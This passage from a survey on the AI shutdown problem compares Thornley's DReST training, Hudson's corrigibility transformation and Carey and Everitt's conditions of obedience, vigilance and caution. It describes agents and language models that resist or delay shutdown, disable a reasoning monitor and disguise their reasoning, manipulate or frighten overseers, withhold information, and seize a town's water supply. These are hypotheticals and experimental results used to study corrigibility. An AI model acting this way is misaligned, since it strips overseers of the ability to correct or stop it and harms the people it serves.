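With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the multiplier in the first run is 1. If the agent chooses a long run, the multiplier in the second run is 0.9^0.5, about 0.95, for another long run and 0.9^−0.5, about 1.05, for a short one. After ten long runs in a row, the multipliers are 0.59 for a long run and 1.69 for a short one. An agent that could count its runs would alternate, but this one can't, so the best it can do is choose the length at random with equal odds and then collect all it can. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this reward over a series of two or more runs has the highest possible score on both measures.

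Designers will rarely know m for a real task. Thornley and colleagues therefore also trained agents without dividing by m, in a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth between 0.01 and 100. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 is a low bar, since an agent reaches it by choosing one length about 89% of the time. They argue that even a lopsided random choice is enough, because an agent choosing at random with uneven odds would still be foolish to give something up to skew those odds further.

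### Gridworld experiments

The first experiments used gridworlds, small maps of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time. In the main gridworld, each run ended after 4 steps, or after 8 if the agent stepped on a delay button. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default" agents that earned the value of each coin, for 131,072 runs each. Each agent was just a table listing the probability of every move in every situation.

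By the end of training, the default agents averaged 0.936 on Usefulness and 0.199 on Neutrality, which is about what a 97–3 split between the two lengths would give. The DReST agents averaged 0.900 on Usefulness and 0.995 on Neutrality. They pressed the button about half the time and took the best coin they could reach in the time they had. They also learned about as fast as the default agents.

Those agents were trained only on the map they were tested on. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many maps and tested them on new ones. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each, with five random starts.

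| Agent | Neutrality on new maps | Usefulness on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

On maps they had not trained on, the DReST agents were 11% and 18% more useful than the default agents, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The default agents were still more useful on the training maps. The researchers' explanation is that a partly random policy is less likely to memorise the training maps, much as other kinds of deliberate noise help networks to generalise.

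These gains in the Usefulness score don't mean that the DReST agents collected more. On a map where the best short run collects 2 and the best long run collects 4, an agent that always chooses the long run and scores 0.667 collects about 2.7. An agent that chooses each length half the time and scores 0.742 at both collects about 2.2 on average. The Neutrality scores are also well below 1. A score of 0.747 corresponds to a 79–21 split between the two lengths.

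### From coins to language models

Cullen and colleagues also used DReST to fine-tune a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the coin problem. On 1,000 new problems, it chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times, and never took an inferior one. A copy trained with the default reward chose the best long option every time. They then offered both models a chance to influence a human overseer, which would raise the expected reward but reduce human oversight. The default model took it in 91% of cases and the DReST model in 47%.

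That is a large drop, but a model would also produce about 47% if training had only taught it to toss a coin between sensible-looking options. A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this better, using two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training prompts describe ordinary tasks. In one, the model has to write a policy memo and can choose a version that will score 7 or 6 out of 10 in the default time, or one that will score 10 or 8 if it requests extra time. DReST rewards it for choosing the 7 and the 10 equally often.

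After training, both models chose a long run about half the time on 500 prompts about new kinds of task. Qwen's probability of doing so fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both had a Usefulness of 1.000.

The more important test used gambles, which the training prompts did not contain. In one, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of shutting down early, with a speech worth 4 points, and a 40% chance of shutting down late, with a speech worth 9. It can spend some of its time changing those chances to 30% and 70%, but this lowers the value of the speech to 3 or 8. Leaving the odds alone gives an expected score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0, and changing them gives 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5. A model that maximises its expected score will therefore change the odds, while a model that won't give up points to change its running time will leave them alone,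 because changing them loses it a point whether it shuts down early or late.

| Model | Mean probability of changing the odds | Share of prompts where changing them was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.620 | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before training | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.227 | 0.0% |

Training did more than make the models choose at random. Random choice would have moved both models' probability of paying to prolong their run towards 0.5, but Qwen's went past 0.5 and Llama's moved further away from it. However, the target was zero, and a Qwen model that sampled its answers would still pay about three times in ten.

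The control prompts make Qwen's result more convincing than Llama's. When changing the shutdown odds improved the score at every running time, Qwen favoured changing them, as it should. Llama had become reluctant to change them even then, and may have learned something closer to "don't touch the shutdown odds". When changing the odds required no sacrifice, Qwen was close to indifferent, as the theory predicts. This means it would delay shutdown roughly half the time when doing so required no sacrifice.

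The comparison uses untrained models as its baseline, so it can't show how much of the change fine-tuning of any kind on such prompts would have caused. The main test also let models pay only to run longer, so it can't detect a willingness to pay for an earlier shutdown.

### What an even mixture costs

Thorstad objects that an agent can perform worse without getting a lower Usefulness score. In his example, pressing the button lengthens a run from 2 steps to 5. He points out that an agent that always presses it and an agent that randomises are both "maximally useful", although the first collects more coins. In the table of four policies, with N = 9, the even mixture earns 5 coins on average and the always-long policy earns 9. This gap grows without limit as more coins are placed within reach of the longer run.

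With two running times, the mixture earns (1 + N)/2, which is more than half of the N that the always-long policy earns. If there are k equally likely running times and only the longest is worth much, the mixture earns little more than 1/k of what the always-long policy does. An agent with ten possible stopping points could therefore lose nearly nine-tenths of its output and still have a perfect score.

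Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either the tax office will jail you or it won't, and in both cases you would be better off keeping the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying affects whether you go to jail. An agent that asks only what is best for a run of each given length similarly ignores its ability to affect the length.

Thornley and colleagues write that they did not define Usefulness as the expected value of coins because the best agent would then always choose the longer run, and more capable agents with that preference might resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues list the difference between their score and ordinary usefulness among the limitations of their work. The agent's designers want it to disregard what it overlooks in Thorstad's comparison. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether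 the loss in usefulness is justified. Thorstad doubts that it is because he finds the arguments that agents will resist shutdown incomplete.

Cullen and colleagues, who are on Thornley's side, answer the charge of poor performance by saying that an agent of the intended kind would behave like an ordinary expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect how long it runs. This is no handicap on most tasks, because somebody else decides when the agent stops. An overseer who wants nine coins can extend the run, and the agent won't resist. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether such agents perform well by the ordinary measure.

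The answer covers many cases, but not those in which an agent has to secure the time it needs. In the mayor's speech example, the model that passes the test loses half a point of expected score. A robot with a low battery may be another such case if running out of charge counts as shutdown, because the condition, taken literally, implies that the robot shouldn't interrupt its work to recharge. Thorstad's objection therefore shows that the two scores don't establish competence in the ordinary sense, and that anyone who uses them should also report the raw number of coins.

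### Corrigible goals that keep their performance

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* claims to avoid the performance penalty entirely. It criticises Thornley's approach for that penalty and for treating a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Hudson instead proposes a way to rebuild almost any goal so that the agent accepts changes to it.

A goal here consists of a reward function R and a discount factor γ, which sets how much future rewards count. An update is any change of goal, including shutdown, that arrives through a designated channel. The test for a goal compares the real world with an altered one in which updates fail to change the goal but everything else in the agent's environment works the same way. The goal is *corrigible* if the set of best actions is the same in both worlds, in every situation and for any choice of the states in which updates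 fail. The stamp collector that expects a switch to bottle caps fails this test because it has a reason to jam the channel only in the real world.

The transformation starts by giving the agent the power to refuse any update at no cost. This sounds like the opposite of corrigibility, but it makes every other way of blocking updates a waste of effort. The agent then gets a new goal with γ = 0, so that it considers only the reward for its present action. If a₀ is an action combined with refusing updates, and a₁ is the same action combined with accepting them, the new reward is

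R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ · [i = 1]

where Q_G(s, a₀) is the total future reward that the original goal G would lead the agent to expect from taking the action in situation s and refusing updates. The bracket equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses, and δ is a small bonus. The agent thus gets credit as if it had refused, whether or not it does, and a little extra for accepting.

Hudson's example is an agent that must cross a tile that usually triggers a shutdown request on its way to a target. It can make a detour to press a button that disables the tile. With invented values and a bonus of 0.5, its options look like this:

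| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 1 | 10.5 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The original agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If its designers forbid refusal, it presses the button. The transformed agent also goes straight to the target, but it accepts shutdown. It receives its reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, so it also gains nothing by altering its own goal afterwards.

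### Goals that pass trivially

Hudson wants goals to be "competitive" as well as corrigible but doesn't formally define "competitive", so its meaning has to be inferred from two results. The first is that the transformed agent does as well as the original agent, judged by the original goal, up to the first update request. The second is that no corrigible goal does better by that standard when the goal persists through every update. Both results assume that an action's consequences don't depend on the agent's goal, except that the agent may be more likely to keep its present goal.

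The definition of corrigibility alone doesn't exclude idle agents. If the reward is always zero, all actions are equally good in both the real world and the altered one, so the two sets of best actions match and the goal is corrigible. An agent with this goal might take any action or stay idle.

A goal that rewards refusing correction can also satisfy the definition. If γ is 0 and the agent earns 1 for refusing an update and 0 for accepting it, refusing is the best action in both worlds, so the goal is formally corrigible even though the agent rejects every correction. Hudson's theorems apply only to "basic" goals, which place no value on which goal the agent has. This goal is also basic, because it rewards the act of refusing regardless of the result.

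Hudson's transformation is sounder than the definition. Applied to the refuser's goal, it gives the agent 1 either way plus a bonus for accepting, so the agent accepts. It improves the constant goal less, because the agent then accepts updates but remains indifferent to everything else, including whether it presses a button that stops updates from arriving. Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage blocking updates when doing so leaves the agent no worse off, and advises builders to make tampering with the channel at least slightly worse for the agent. A constant goal rates all outcomes equally, so the advice doesn't help here.

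Competitiveness doesn't exclude the idle agent either unless the original goal ranks work above idleness, since a transformed constant goal is fully competitive with a constant goal. The 2015 requirement to maximise U_N likewise depends on how the programmers defined good work.

### How transformed goals behaved in tests

Hudson tested the method against ordinary training and three simpler remedies: a small reward for accepting updates, a large one, and removing the option to refuse. One gridworld had a legitimate shutdown tile and an illegitimate one, each with a 90% chance of triggering. The agent was meant to disable only the illegitimate tile. Over 64 training runs, agents with transformed goals accepted legitimate shutdown 89% of the time when both tiles were active and 92% when only the legitimate one was, about as often as the tile would trigger. No other method reached 10%. Agents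 that could not refuse learned to disable the legitimate tile in 63% and 80% of runs, respectively.

In the other gridworld, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them stop picking it. Ordinary agents refused about 95% of the updates. Agents that could not refuse mostly avoided supervised fruit. Agents with transformed goals accepted 95% to 98% of the updates. Agents given a large reward for accepting did so nearly as often where fruit was plentiful, but only 74% of the time where it was scarce. Like the shutdown-seeker, these agents also tended to seek out the intervention, walking past ripe fruit next to them to find supervised fruit that would get them updated.

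A third experiment gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it caught them. When told to pass the tests and avoid getting caught, the models disabled the monitor in 73% of cases. When told to pursue the transformed version of the goal, they disabled it in 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost none. This is weaker evidence than the gridworlds provide. The second instruction told the models to act as if they would disable the monitor without really disabling it, so the results may show little more than that they follow instructions.

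The models kept cheating in 92% of cases under the transformed goal. This was intended, because the transformation is supposed to leave pursuit of the original goal unchanged, but it means people depend entirely on the monitor to notice what the models are doing.

### What the original goal has to supply

In Carey and Everitt's account, corrigibility requires more than obedience. The overseer must also know enough to request shutdown when it is needed (vigilance), and shutdown must not cause harm (caution). Hudson says the transformation handles obedience and the original goal can handle vigilance and caution.

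It is hard to make the transformed agent vigilant about its own faults, because it values its actions as if it were going to refuse every update. Suppose its goal is to keep patients healthy and it discovers a fault in its own dosing program. Reporting the fault would normally be worthwhile because somebody could then switch the agent off in time. But the agent calculates as if it will never be switched off, so a report has no value to it as a route to shutdown. To get vigilance, designers would have to reward keeping people informed for its own sake. Hudson mentions a variant for cases where the original goal favours an update, which credits the agent with the better of refusing and accepting. That helps only if the original goal already favours correction when correction is good.

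A transformed agent also has no more reason than the utility-indifferent one to prepare for being switched off, for example by giving the machines it programs a working stop command. Hudson adds an extension that penalizes agents for creating other agents that are not corrigible, but it assumes that the designers already have a list of the actions that would create one. That list would have to include programming a crane controller that ignores the stop command.

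## Requiring obedience, an alert overseer and harmless shutdown

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* relies on the agent's original goal to keep the overseer informed and make shutdown harmless. Carey and Everitt include both requirements in the definition of corrigibility. An agent solves a shutdown problem only if the human's expected utility is at least zero, the neutral level. They call a policy that achieves this *beneficial*. They wanted a definition that provably guarantees this result whatever goal the agent has. The 2015 list does not guarantee it, because an agent with a harmful goal can satisfy the list.

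### The three conditions

In their model, D1 is what the agent does before the request, H = 0 is a request to shut down, S = 0 means that the system is off, and U is the human's utility. The definition needs three more pieces of notation:

- o is everything the overseer can observe when deciding what to request.
- do(H = 0) means that someone inserts a shutdown request from outside, regardless of what the overseer would have asked for.
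- U_{S=0} is the utility the human would get if something forced the system off, given whatever the agent had already done at D1.

A policy π is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

1. Obedience: P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system is certain to shut down if it gets a shutdown request.
2. Ensured vigilance: with probability 1, if E^π[U | o] < E^π[U_{S=0} | o], then H = 0. The overseer requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, the human can expect to do worse than under shutdown.
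3. Caution: E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down leaves the human, on average, no worse off than the neutral level.

In the vigilance condition, E^π[U | o] accounts for everything that happens under the policy, including any requested shutdown. If the overseer is certain to request shutdown and the agent is certain to comply, the two sides of the comparison are equal. The condition fails if continuing would be worse than stopping and there is any chance that the overseer won't ask. It allows unnecessary requests, so an overseer who always asks for shutdown is vigilant.

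Vigilance depends on the human as well as the agent. Carey and Everitt accept that an agent is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular human and interaction, so a chatbot that meets the definition with an attentive user may fail it with a distracted one.

They argue that obedience also covers much of the 2015 description of corrigibility. A shutdown request has to result in shutdown, so the agent can't leave a shutdown button broken if that would stop the request from working. The event S = 0 includes shutting down any subagents, which covers part of the requirement that a corrigible agent build only corrigible successors. But none of the three conditions requires an agent to let people modify it, which the 2015 description also included.

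### Why the conditions guarantee no net harm

The proof that a shutdown instructable policy is beneficial takes only a few steps:

1. Take any observation o that the overseer might make, and suppose that after it the human can expect less from what will happen than from a forced shutdown.
2. By vigilance, the overseer is then certain to request shutdown.
3. By obedience, the system is then certain to shut down.
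4. What will happen is therefore a shutdown, so the two expectations are equal. This contradicts the supposition, which means that E^π[U | o] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0} | o] for every possible observation.
5. Average both sides over the observations. Forcing the system off can't change what the overseer saw beforehand, so both averages use the same probabilities, and E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}].
6. By caution, E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so E^π[U] ≥ 0.

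Carey and Everitt use the same facts but arrange the argument a little differently, separating the observations that call for a shutdown request from the rest. The chatbot that respects its user and obeys provides a simple check, since it is worth 1/2 to the user on average, compared with 0 for a forced shutdown.

Caution is used only in the last step. Obedience and vigilance alone imply that the human does at least as well as under shutdown, but shutdown may be very bad for the human if the agent has made it so.

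The guarantee concerns expected utility, so it allows gambles. A policy that gives the human +1 with probability 0.99 and −90 with probability 0.01 has an expected utility of 0.09 and counts as beneficial. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects any aversion to risk, so someone who dreads the bad outcome would assign it a utility well below −90.

### Obedience to requests that never come

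Suppose a chatbot steers its users so well that nobody ever asks it to stop, though it would ignore them if they did. It never disobeys a request that anyone makes, so it satisfies the weaker condition that Carey and Everitt call obedience *on distribution*:

P^π(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0.

The probability that the overseer requests shutdown and the system keeps running is zero if requests never occur. The stronger condition requires that the system would shut down if a request arrived anyway. The chatbot would ignore the request, so P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) is 0 instead of the required 1.

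The benefit proof doesn't need the stronger form of obedience, because it uses only requests that the overseer actually makes. If the chatbot's steering traps people in conversations that harm them, it also fails the vigilance requirement. The stronger form matters when running is the better option in every situation that normally arises. A chatbot that everyone enjoys talking to, but that would refuse to stop if asked, is vigilant in the required sense, cautious and beneficial, and it never disobeys on distribution. But if a user's wishes changed, they would have no way to stop it. Carey and Everitt require full obedience because even a rare lapse leaves some possible worlds in which people suffer from losing control of the agent.

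Full obedience still tests only how the agent responds to a request, not whether people can make one. A chatbot could delete the stop button from its window and still count as obedient, provided it would comply with any request that got through. Only the vigilance requirement rules this out, and only in situations where continuing is worse than stopping.

Thorstad thinks that different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances, so his version of the problem specifies when the agent must comply. For arguments about existential risk, he considers only circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. This requires much less of designers, but an agent that obeyed only in those circumstances would have to recognise them, whereas obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense doesn't depend on the agent's judgement about whether a request matters.

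### An obedient agent that manipulates its overseer

An obedient agent can still do harm if it affects what its overseer asks for. Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent that uses utility indifference, which compensates an agent for whatever it would lose by being shut down. The human is equally likely to want the agent running or shut down. The human asks for shutdown exactly when it is wanted unless the agent manipulates them at D1, in which case they make only half of the needed requests.

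The agent's normal reward is 1 for running plus a small bonus γ for manipulating the human. After a shutdown request, it loses reward if it keeps running. An indifferent agent chooses its first action as if no request will come, so it takes the bonus. It then obeys whatever the human asks for:

| Case | Probability | What happens | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wants it to run | 1/2 | no request, the agent runs | +1 |
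| Human wants it off, manipulation fails | 1/4 | request, the agent stops | 0 |
| Human wants it off, manipulation works | 1/4 | no request, the agent runs | −3 |

The expected utility is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−3) = −1/4. An agent that was always off would give the human 0, and one that obeyed without manipulating would give 1/2. (The original diagram and text appear to contain misprints. Taken literally, the diagram's formulas make running harmful even to a human who wants it, and they give −1/2. The text has −4 for the harmful case. The payoffs of +1 and −3 used here reproduce the reported result of −1/4.)

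The agent is fully obedient, and a forced shutdown would not harm the human, so vigilance is the only condition it fails. It also has no incentive to avoid shutdown. It manipulates the human to get the bonus, and the human's failure to request shutdown is a side effect. A definition that forbade only *incentives* to influence the request would therefore allow this agent. Vigilance excludes it because the condition depends on what the overseer does, regardless of the agent's reasons.

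A refinement by Jessica Taylor, called causal indifference, fails in the same way. It has the agent maximise

E^π[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E^π[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where R_N is its reward for normal operation and R_S its reward for shutting down. The agent thus plans both for a world with a shutdown request and for one without, but ignores its own influence on which of them it is in. This repairs one fault of utility indifference. In the earlier construction example, a causally indifferent agent compares 9.9 + 0 with 10 − 1,000 and writes software that halts the machinery on command. But in the manipulation example, it still collects γ for manipulating the human and gives up nothing in return.

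Carey and Everitt do prove that each kind of indifference can produce instructable behaviour. For utility indifference, the proof assumes four things:

- The agent's best first action leaves the overseer vigilant.
- The agent can still obey on distribution after that action.
- Every possible instruction has some chance of occurring.
- Every available policy is cautious.

The result is only the weaker kind of instructability, which guarantees obedience only on distribution. Causal indifference gives full obedience under weaker assumptions. It requires at least one obedient policy to exist, but the agent need not be able to obey after every first action that suits its normal goal, and some instructions may have no chance of occurring. Both proofs still assume that an indifferent agent will leave its overseer vigilant, and this assumption fails in the manipulation example.

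### Making shutdown too costly to request

Caution deals with an agent that people can stop at any time, but only by leaving themselves worse off. For example, an AI might take over a town's water supply and dismantle the manual controls. It runs the supply somewhat badly, which is worth −1 to the townspeople, but shutting it down would leave them without water, which is worth −10. The AI would comply with a shutdown request, but the townspeople's overseer knows all this and never makes one, because −1 is better than −10.

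This agent is obedient and its overseer is vigilant, but the people it serves remain below the neutral level indefinitely. Carey and Everitt added caution to close this loophole. The AI fails this condition because forced shutdown gives −10. It could have passed by leaving the manual controls in place, since shutting it down would then have done little harm.

The next table compares this agent with others that each fail exactly one condition. "Never stop" is the chatbot from the first section that keeps talking when its user asks it to stop.

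| Policy | Obedient | Overseer vigilant | Cautious | Human's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | yes | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| Never stop | no | yes | yes | −1 |
| Manipulate, then obey | yes | no | yes | −1/4 |
| Indispensable | yes | yes | no | −1 |
| Always off | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

Each of the three policies that miss one condition has negative expected utility, so no two of the conditions guarantee a benefit without the third.

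### Idle and frightening agents still pass

An agent that is always off satisfies all three conditions when shutdown is worth 0. It is obedient because it is off after any request. Its policy always results in shutdown, so the human can never expect to do worse than under shutdown, and even a sleeping overseer counts as vigilant. The caution condition holds because the shutdown does no harm.

An idle machine does better under the formal model than under the informal description of 2015, which requires it to repair or report a broken shutdown button. In the formal model, shutdown has to follow a request, but the request doesn't have to cause it, so a machine that is already off meets the requirement even if its button is broken.

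Carey and Everitt know that their conditions admit this agent, and note that a cautious agent that always shuts down must be beneficial, because zero utility is enough. In a theorem about a related property, they add the assumption that the agent does not shut down indiscriminately, P^π(S = 0) ≠ 1, but they leave it out of the definition of shutdown instructability. Including it would exclude very little, since an agent that almost always shuts down would still satisfy it.

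Another possible remedy is to raise the neutral level. Carey and Everitt point out that one can shift any utility function so that zero stands for whatever level people require. If people required at least 1/4 from the chatbot, all its utilities would fall by 1/4 and the idle chatbot would score −1/4. But forced shutdown would also score −1/4 for the chatbot that respects and obeys its user, so that chatbot would fail caution even though its expected utility was still positive. The definition uses the same zero for caution and usefulness, so raising it enough to rule out useless agents can also make shutdown count as harmful.

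An agent that frightens its overseer can also meet all three requirements. Suppose the chatbot opens every conversation with a false warning that it is malfunctioning. Every user asks it to stop, and it does. The chatbot is obedient, and its users count as vigilant because a vigilant user may also ask it to stop unnecessarily. If the fright does no lasting harm, shutdown is worth 0 and the chatbot is cautious. Its users get 0 on average, whereas an honest chatbot would have given them 1/2.

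If the fright itself lowered the value for the user by 1, forced shutdown would be worth −1 and caution would exclude the chatbot. Caution therefore provides part of what was missing from the debate over agents that seek their own shutdown. It allows the honest request for shutdown that Thorstad wanted to permit, and it rules out an agent that wrecks a laboratory to get itself switched off, because the damage would leave people below the neutral level even after the shutdown. It does this without defining deceit, but for the same reason it also allows lies that lead to a harmless shutdown.

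### Manipulation that comes with benefits

The definition can also admit an agent that does people a lot of good and some harm. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. Suppose the cure is worth 100 to the human, the manipulation does 30 worth of harm, and shutting the agent down first would leave the human at 0. Letting it run gives the human 70, so a vigilant overseer need not ask it to stop. If the agent also obeyed such requests, it would pass all three conditions, yet the human would be 30 worse off than with an agent that provided the cure without the manipulation.

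The definition also allows an agent to manipulate people's moods, their preferences, or their instructions about anything other than shutdown, if it does enough good to make up for it. Under the same condition, an agent could even manipulate its overseer into being vigilant. The ban on attempted manipulation is the largest part of the 2015 description that Carey and Everitt gave up.

How serious this is depends largely on what U includes. Extra computing power might make the agent harder to control next year. If U weights that risk correctly and the overseer knows about it, letting the agent run may have negative expected value, in which case a vigilant overseer will request shutdown. But the model includes only one request, so any loss of control over later requests has to be counted as a harm in U. Someone has to anticipate that harm, and an agent that is good at manipulation may make this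 difficult.

### Harms that averages conceal

Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent in words as one that people can "always" shut down without disutility. The formula E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0 requires less, because it averages over everything that might happen. The following example is not theirs and shows the difference. An agent ends up in one of two equally likely states, and the overseer can see which:

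| | Running | Shut down |
|---|---|---|
| State A | −7 | −8 |
| State B | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the agent obeys every shutdown request. In state A, running is slightly better than stopping, so a vigilant overseer need not request shutdown. In state B, running and stopping are equally good. The average value of shutdown is 0, so the agent is cautious. It is therefore shutdown instructable, and its expected utility is at least zero, as the proof shows.

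Yet the human in state A has no good option left. The agent might have taken control of the water supply there, as in the earlier example, while in state B it might have made a discovery that people keep after they switch it off. The benefit in state B offsets the harm in state A, but someone who ends up in state A gets none of that benefit.

One fix is to require that shutdown be harmless after every observation, so that E^π[U_{S=0} | o] ≥ 0 for each o. This excludes the agent in the table, but it also excludes agents that are merely unlucky, because U measures how well things go for the human, whatever the cause. If state A is an earthquake, people will be below the neutral level whether or not a well-behaved rescue robot is running. A better fix would compare the outcome of shutdown in each state with how people would have fared in that state without the agent. Designers would then have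 to estimate that baseline, which is harder than using a fixed zero.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) suggests a state-by-state approach. Its definition of not resisting shutdown is looser than shutdown instructability, because an agent may resist for a while, and may even improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. But the definition lets designers count as safe only the states where the agent shuts down harmlessly, so good outcomes in other states can't offset a harmful shutdown. Designers would still have to know which shutdowns are harmless.

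Averaging causes a similar problem for vigilance, because the condition uses only what the overseer can observe. In another invented example, running is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, and shutdown is worth 0. The agent knows which outcome running would produce. If it tells the overseer, the overseer stops it when the outcome would be bad, and the human's expected value is 0.9. If it says nothing, the expected value of running is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, which is above zero, so the overseer is vigilant without ever asking for shutdown.

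The silent agent meets all of Carey and Everitt's conditions but leaves the human 0.5 worse off than an honest agent would. Their claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information therefore seems too strong. Their conditions do ensure that an agent can't withhold so much information that continuing becomes worse, on average, than stopping. A designer who wanted openness would have to require it separately.

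### Adding usefulness as a separate objective

Having defined a property that an idle machine can satisfy, Carey and Everitt propose to get useful work through *constrained optimisation*. Designers choose any reward function R for the agent's task. The algorithm considers all the available policies, discards those that aren't obedient, don't ensure vigilance or aren't cautious, and picks the policy with the highest expected R from the rest. In symbols, it maximises E^π[R] subject to

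- P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,
- P^π(C = 0) = 1, where C is 0 if the overseer is vigilant and 1 otherwise,
- E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

If at least one policy meets the three constraints, the output does too, and the benefit proof applies to it. Carey and Everitt call the proof immediate because the constraints are the definition.

For example, the chatbot rewarded for minutes of conversation does best without constraints by ignoring requests, which earns 60 minutes. Steering users away from stopping earns 50, respecting and obeying them earns 30, and staying off earns 0. The obedience constraint rules out ignoring requests, and the vigilance constraint rules out steering users away from stopping. The algorithm then picks the policy that respects and obeys users, because it earns more than staying off.

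The idle policy was available, but the agent didn't choose it because R gave it no reward. If R had rewarded saving electricity, the agent would have stayed idle. Usefulness therefore depends on a function that the designers have to supply, as it did with the 2015 requirement to maximise U_N. An agent that maximises a mistaken U_N can do unlimited harm while nobody is asking it to stop. Under constrained optimisation, a mistaken R can waste the agent's effort, but the human still expects at least the neutral level, provided the constraints are correct.

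Combining the constraints with a reward for work also gives the agent a reason to keep its overseer alert. Suppose the user tends to forget that they can stop the chatbot, and the chatbot can't tell on its own when it is unwelcome. Waiting for requests would then violate the vigilance constraint. If a reminder takes 2 minutes out of the conversation, reminding the user and then obeying earns 28, while staying off still earns 0, so the chatbot gives the reminder. Hudson's transformed agent had no comparable reason to report its own faults.

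If no practical reminder works, the idle policy may be the only one left. The algorithm will then return that policy, and the designers will have a provably beneficial machine that does nothing. This may be the right result for an agent that nobody can supervise.

### Constraints that depend on the human's true utility

Carey and Everitt acknowledge a serious difficulty with their algorithm. Vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility function, so using the constraints directly requires access to U and an accurate model of the environment. Designers with access to U could build an agent that maximises it, which would make instructions unnecessary or at least much less useful. Corrigibility was also supposed to protect people from mistakes in the agent's goal, and a method that requires a correct account of what people value can't protect them when that account is wrong.

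*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes the same objection from outside this line of work. It says that such work assumes an explicit baseline for human utility, which limits its practical use and leaves open how to specify a good reward function.

The constraints do require less than a complete utility function, though. To pick the best policy, a maximiser has to compare them all. To be vigilant, an overseer only has to judge, for each thing they might see, whether stopping would be better than carrying on. A night watchman can tell that a burning factory should stop production without knowing which of its products is most valuable.

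Rough estimates can be enough if they err in the right direction. If the overseer always underestimates the value of running and overestimates the value of stopping, it will ask for every shutdown that is needed. Caution needs an estimate that errs the other way and makes shutdown look worse than it is, so that any agent that meets the requirement on the estimate also meets it in fact. But the less people know about an agent's effects, the wider the safety margins in these estimates must be, and with wide enough margins the overseer will ask for shutdown every time, so in practice the agent is always off.

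Safety may also not require certainty. Suppose running the agent is never worse than stopping it by more than M, the overseer fails to request a needed shutdown with probability at most v, and the agent fails to stop after a request with probability at most e. The human's expected utility is then at most (v + e) × M below that of shutdown. With M = 1,000, a relay that sticks once in a billion presses lowers expected utility by at most a millionth of a unit, while an overseer who misses one needed request in a hundred may lower it by 10. In this calculation, the overseer's attention matters far more than the hardware, and the acceptable rate of lapses depends on how much damage the agent could do.

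### Proposed substitutes

Carey and Everitt list existing methods that aim at something close to vigilance and caution without full knowledge of human values. For vigilance, they mention four:

- AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the overseer.
- Designers could train the agent to describe the consequences of its plans in detail.
- Indifference methods could remove the agent's incentive to lie.
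- Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could detect lies.

They expect that some of these methods won't guarantee vigilance. Their manipulation example is a reason to doubt the third method, because the indifferent agent in that example distorted the overseer's requests without any incentive to do so. Better information also doesn't help if the overseer doesn't act on it.

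They suggest making agents cautious by limiting their side effects. One method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. Another rewards the agent for leaving possible future tasks achievable. Both encourage actions with small or reversible effects, without needing an exact account of what people value.

Such limits would catch the AI that dismantled the town's manual controls, because that change is large and hard to undo. But the size of an effect doesn't determine whether it is harmful. Sending a single password to the wrong person changes very little at first but may be disastrous, while a cure for a disease is a large and permanent change that people want. The easiest way for an agent to avoid a penalty on side effects is also to do nothing, so designers who replace caution with such a penalty depend even more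 on the task reward to keep the agent from being idle.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds these substitutes into the agent's objective. Its agent has five separate utility functions for deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The low-impact function extends attainable utility preservation to work with the agent's beliefs. The proposal combines the functions lexicographically, so each takes strict priority over the ones after it. It also bounds the task reward.

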